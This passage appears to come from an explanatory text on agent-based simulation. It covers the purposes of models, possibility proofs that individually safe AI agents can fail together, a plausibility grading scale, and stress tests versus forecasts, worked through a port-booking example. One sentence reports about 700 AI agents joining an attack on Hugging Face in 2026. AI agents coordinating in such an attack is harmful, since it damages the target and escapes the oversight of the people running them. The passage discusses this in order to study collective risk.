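| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Repeated success with data the modeller had not seen | The UK lockdown forecast, with one success so far |
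| Explanation | A plausible chain of causes that leads to a known outcome | The Washington housing model |
| Description | A documented match with a particular case | A model of how a UK water company handles crises |
| Theoretical exposition | Thorough tests of how a mechanism behaves in general | Galán and Izquierdo's long runs of Axelrod's norms |
| Illustration | One clear example of an idea | Schelling's segregation model |
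| Analogy | A helpful way of thinking about something else | Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma |
| Social learning | A shared understanding among the people involved | The farming model from northern Thailand |

A model that succeeds at one purpose needs new evidence before anyone uses it for another. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, used a simulation to illustrate how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. It warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as forecasts, and critics attacked them as such. The book was partly to blame, because it also claimed that the model could already be of some use to decision-makers, without making clear how.

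Modellers disagree about whether agent-based models should predict at all. Moss rejected forecasting as their purpose, and Epstein pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will strike. Supporters of prediction reply that it makes it hardest for modellers to fool themselves, since they can always adjust an explanation to fit data they already have. *What kind of prediction?* (2023) seeks a compromise in which modellers coordinate prediction with their other goals.

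Epstein's example of plate tectonics is weaker than it looks, because the theory has passed other predictive tests, such as measurements of how fast the continents move. A model of AI agents should likewise predict something researchers can check, such as how the agents' behaviour changes when their data arrive late, though it need not forecast the date of a crash.

### One collapse among safe agents

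One simulated collapse is enough to refute the argument that a population of AI agents must be safe because every agent in it has passed a safety test. In the two-server model, each agent passes a test by choosing the emptier server, but together they overload one server.

The simulated agents have to pass the same test as the real ones. The Q-learning investors who withdrew their money too early would be a poor counterexample, because a test of one investor could have revealed the mistake. The developer can also respond by improving the test, for example by giving each agent outdated load data and checking whether it allows for the delay.

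One simulated collapse refutes the claim that safe agents never fail together, but it does not show how often they do. Out of a million possible populations, the simulated one might be the only one that collapses, or all of them might. The weaker claim that safe agents rarely fail together could therefore still be true.

Such a refutation is useful only if somebody relies on the claim. A regulator that approves agents one at a time relies on it, as does a company that never tests its agents in groups. Specialists need less convincing, since guidance such as the Australian government's framework already warns of such failures. Real incidents can also make a simulation unnecessary. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which about 700 OpenAI agents joined, showed that supposedly isolated agents can coordinate.

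The assumptions also have to be possible for the real systems in question, which is Sjölin Wirling's point about kinds of possibility. If a developer claims only that its own agents are safe together, and those agents never act simultaneously, a collapse that requires them to do so is irrelevant to the claim. The modeller has to show only that the agents could sometimes act simultaneously, for instance after a broadcast message, not that they usually do. The modeller also has to show that the collapse doesn't result from some incidental assumption.

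### Grading a claim

Zhao and colleagues propose a Mechanism Plausibility Scale for judging how well a simulation supports an explanation. Each of its four levels builds on the one below.

| Level | What the modeller adds | What the simulation can then show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A working program | What the program does | The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules |
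| 1 | A measurable target pattern | That the program can produce the pattern | Language models playing poker and other games |
| 2 | A hypothesis that links parts of the program to real causes | How the pattern could arise | Schelling's segregation model |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | How plausible that explanation is | A model of a valley's population from 800 to 1350, based on tree rings and soil data |

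Suppose a modeller claims that AI booking agents will cause half-empty ports to turn lorries away. The simulated port has 100 unloading slots a day and 60 lorries. Each lorry has an agent that books two slots in case of delays, then cancels the spare one too late for anyone else to use it. The first 50 agents take all 100 slots, so the other ten lorries have to leave, although 50 slots stay empty. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this problem, because its lorry would always get unloaded.

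The program meets the requirement for level 0. The modeller defines the target as a day on which the port turns lorries away while slots stay empty, which is enough for level 1. The hypothesis is that agents book spare slots because cancelling is free, and each simulated agent represents a haulage company's booking software, which puts the claim at level 2. It does not reach level 3 because the modeller guessed that agents book two slots each. The simulation shows that the agents' bookings could cause the port to turn lorries away, but it does not show that this will happen.

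Booking logs could raise the claim to level 3. The port runs out of slots only if agents book more than 100/60, or 1.67, slots per lorry on average. An average of 2.1 in the logs would support the hypothesis, while 1.2 would count against it. Proof that an agent can remember its lorry's arrival time would not help, because it concerns one agent rather than the port as a whole. Zhao and colleagues found that the developers of several simulations run on language models had evidence that the individual agents worked and mistakenly treated it as evidence about the group.

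The scale is hard to apply consistently. When two reviewers graded 15 papers, their agreement score was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers clarified the guidelines, agreement about the group outcomes rose only to 0.26. They therefore turned the scale into a checklist, and the answers to its questions are probably more informative than the final grade. A high level does not mean that a model forecasts accurately, and a model at level 1 may forecast well without explaining anything.

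### Stress tests and forecasts

A forecast estimates what will happen, or how likely it is. A stress test assumes something bad happens and estimates the damage. For example, a port could test what would happen if every agent booked two slots, without knowing whether any agent will.

A port authority can use such a test to compare remedies under the same conditions, for example a cancellation fee and a limit of one booking per lorry. It can also run a reverse stress test, which starts from the failure and looks for the conditions that cause it. Here the port fails when lorries average more than 1.67 bookings each, so the authority can monitor that average and act before it reaches the threshold.

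The test cannot show whether a remedy is worth its cost. Suppose a bad episode would cost $4 million and a booking limit that prevents it would cost $100,000 a year. The limit pays for itself on average if the chance of an episode is above 2.5% a year. The authority can use this figure without an exact forecast, but it needs some reason to think the risk is above or below 2.5%.

Models can also help decision-makers without producing numbers. Zhao and colleagues describe a project in which researchers spent a year developing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the predictions, but noticing the simulations' errors reminded them of practical concerns, such as wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

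| Evidence | What a regulator may infer | What a regulator may not infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility proof | Testing agents one at a time can miss a collective failure | The failure is likely |
| Stress test | Existing safeguards would be too weak in this scenario, if agents respond as assumed | The scenario will happen, or a system that passes is safe in other scenarios |
| Forecast from a model with a good record | How likely the event is if conditions stay similar | What would happen under a new rule |

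A forecast can mislead a regulator who wants to change something. A model that does not represent the spare bookings might correctly predict from past records that the port will turn lorries away on Mondays, but it could not predict the effect of a cancellation fee. Its past accuracy would also be a much weaker guide once the haulage companies updated their agents, whereas the authority could repeat the stress test with the new booking rule.
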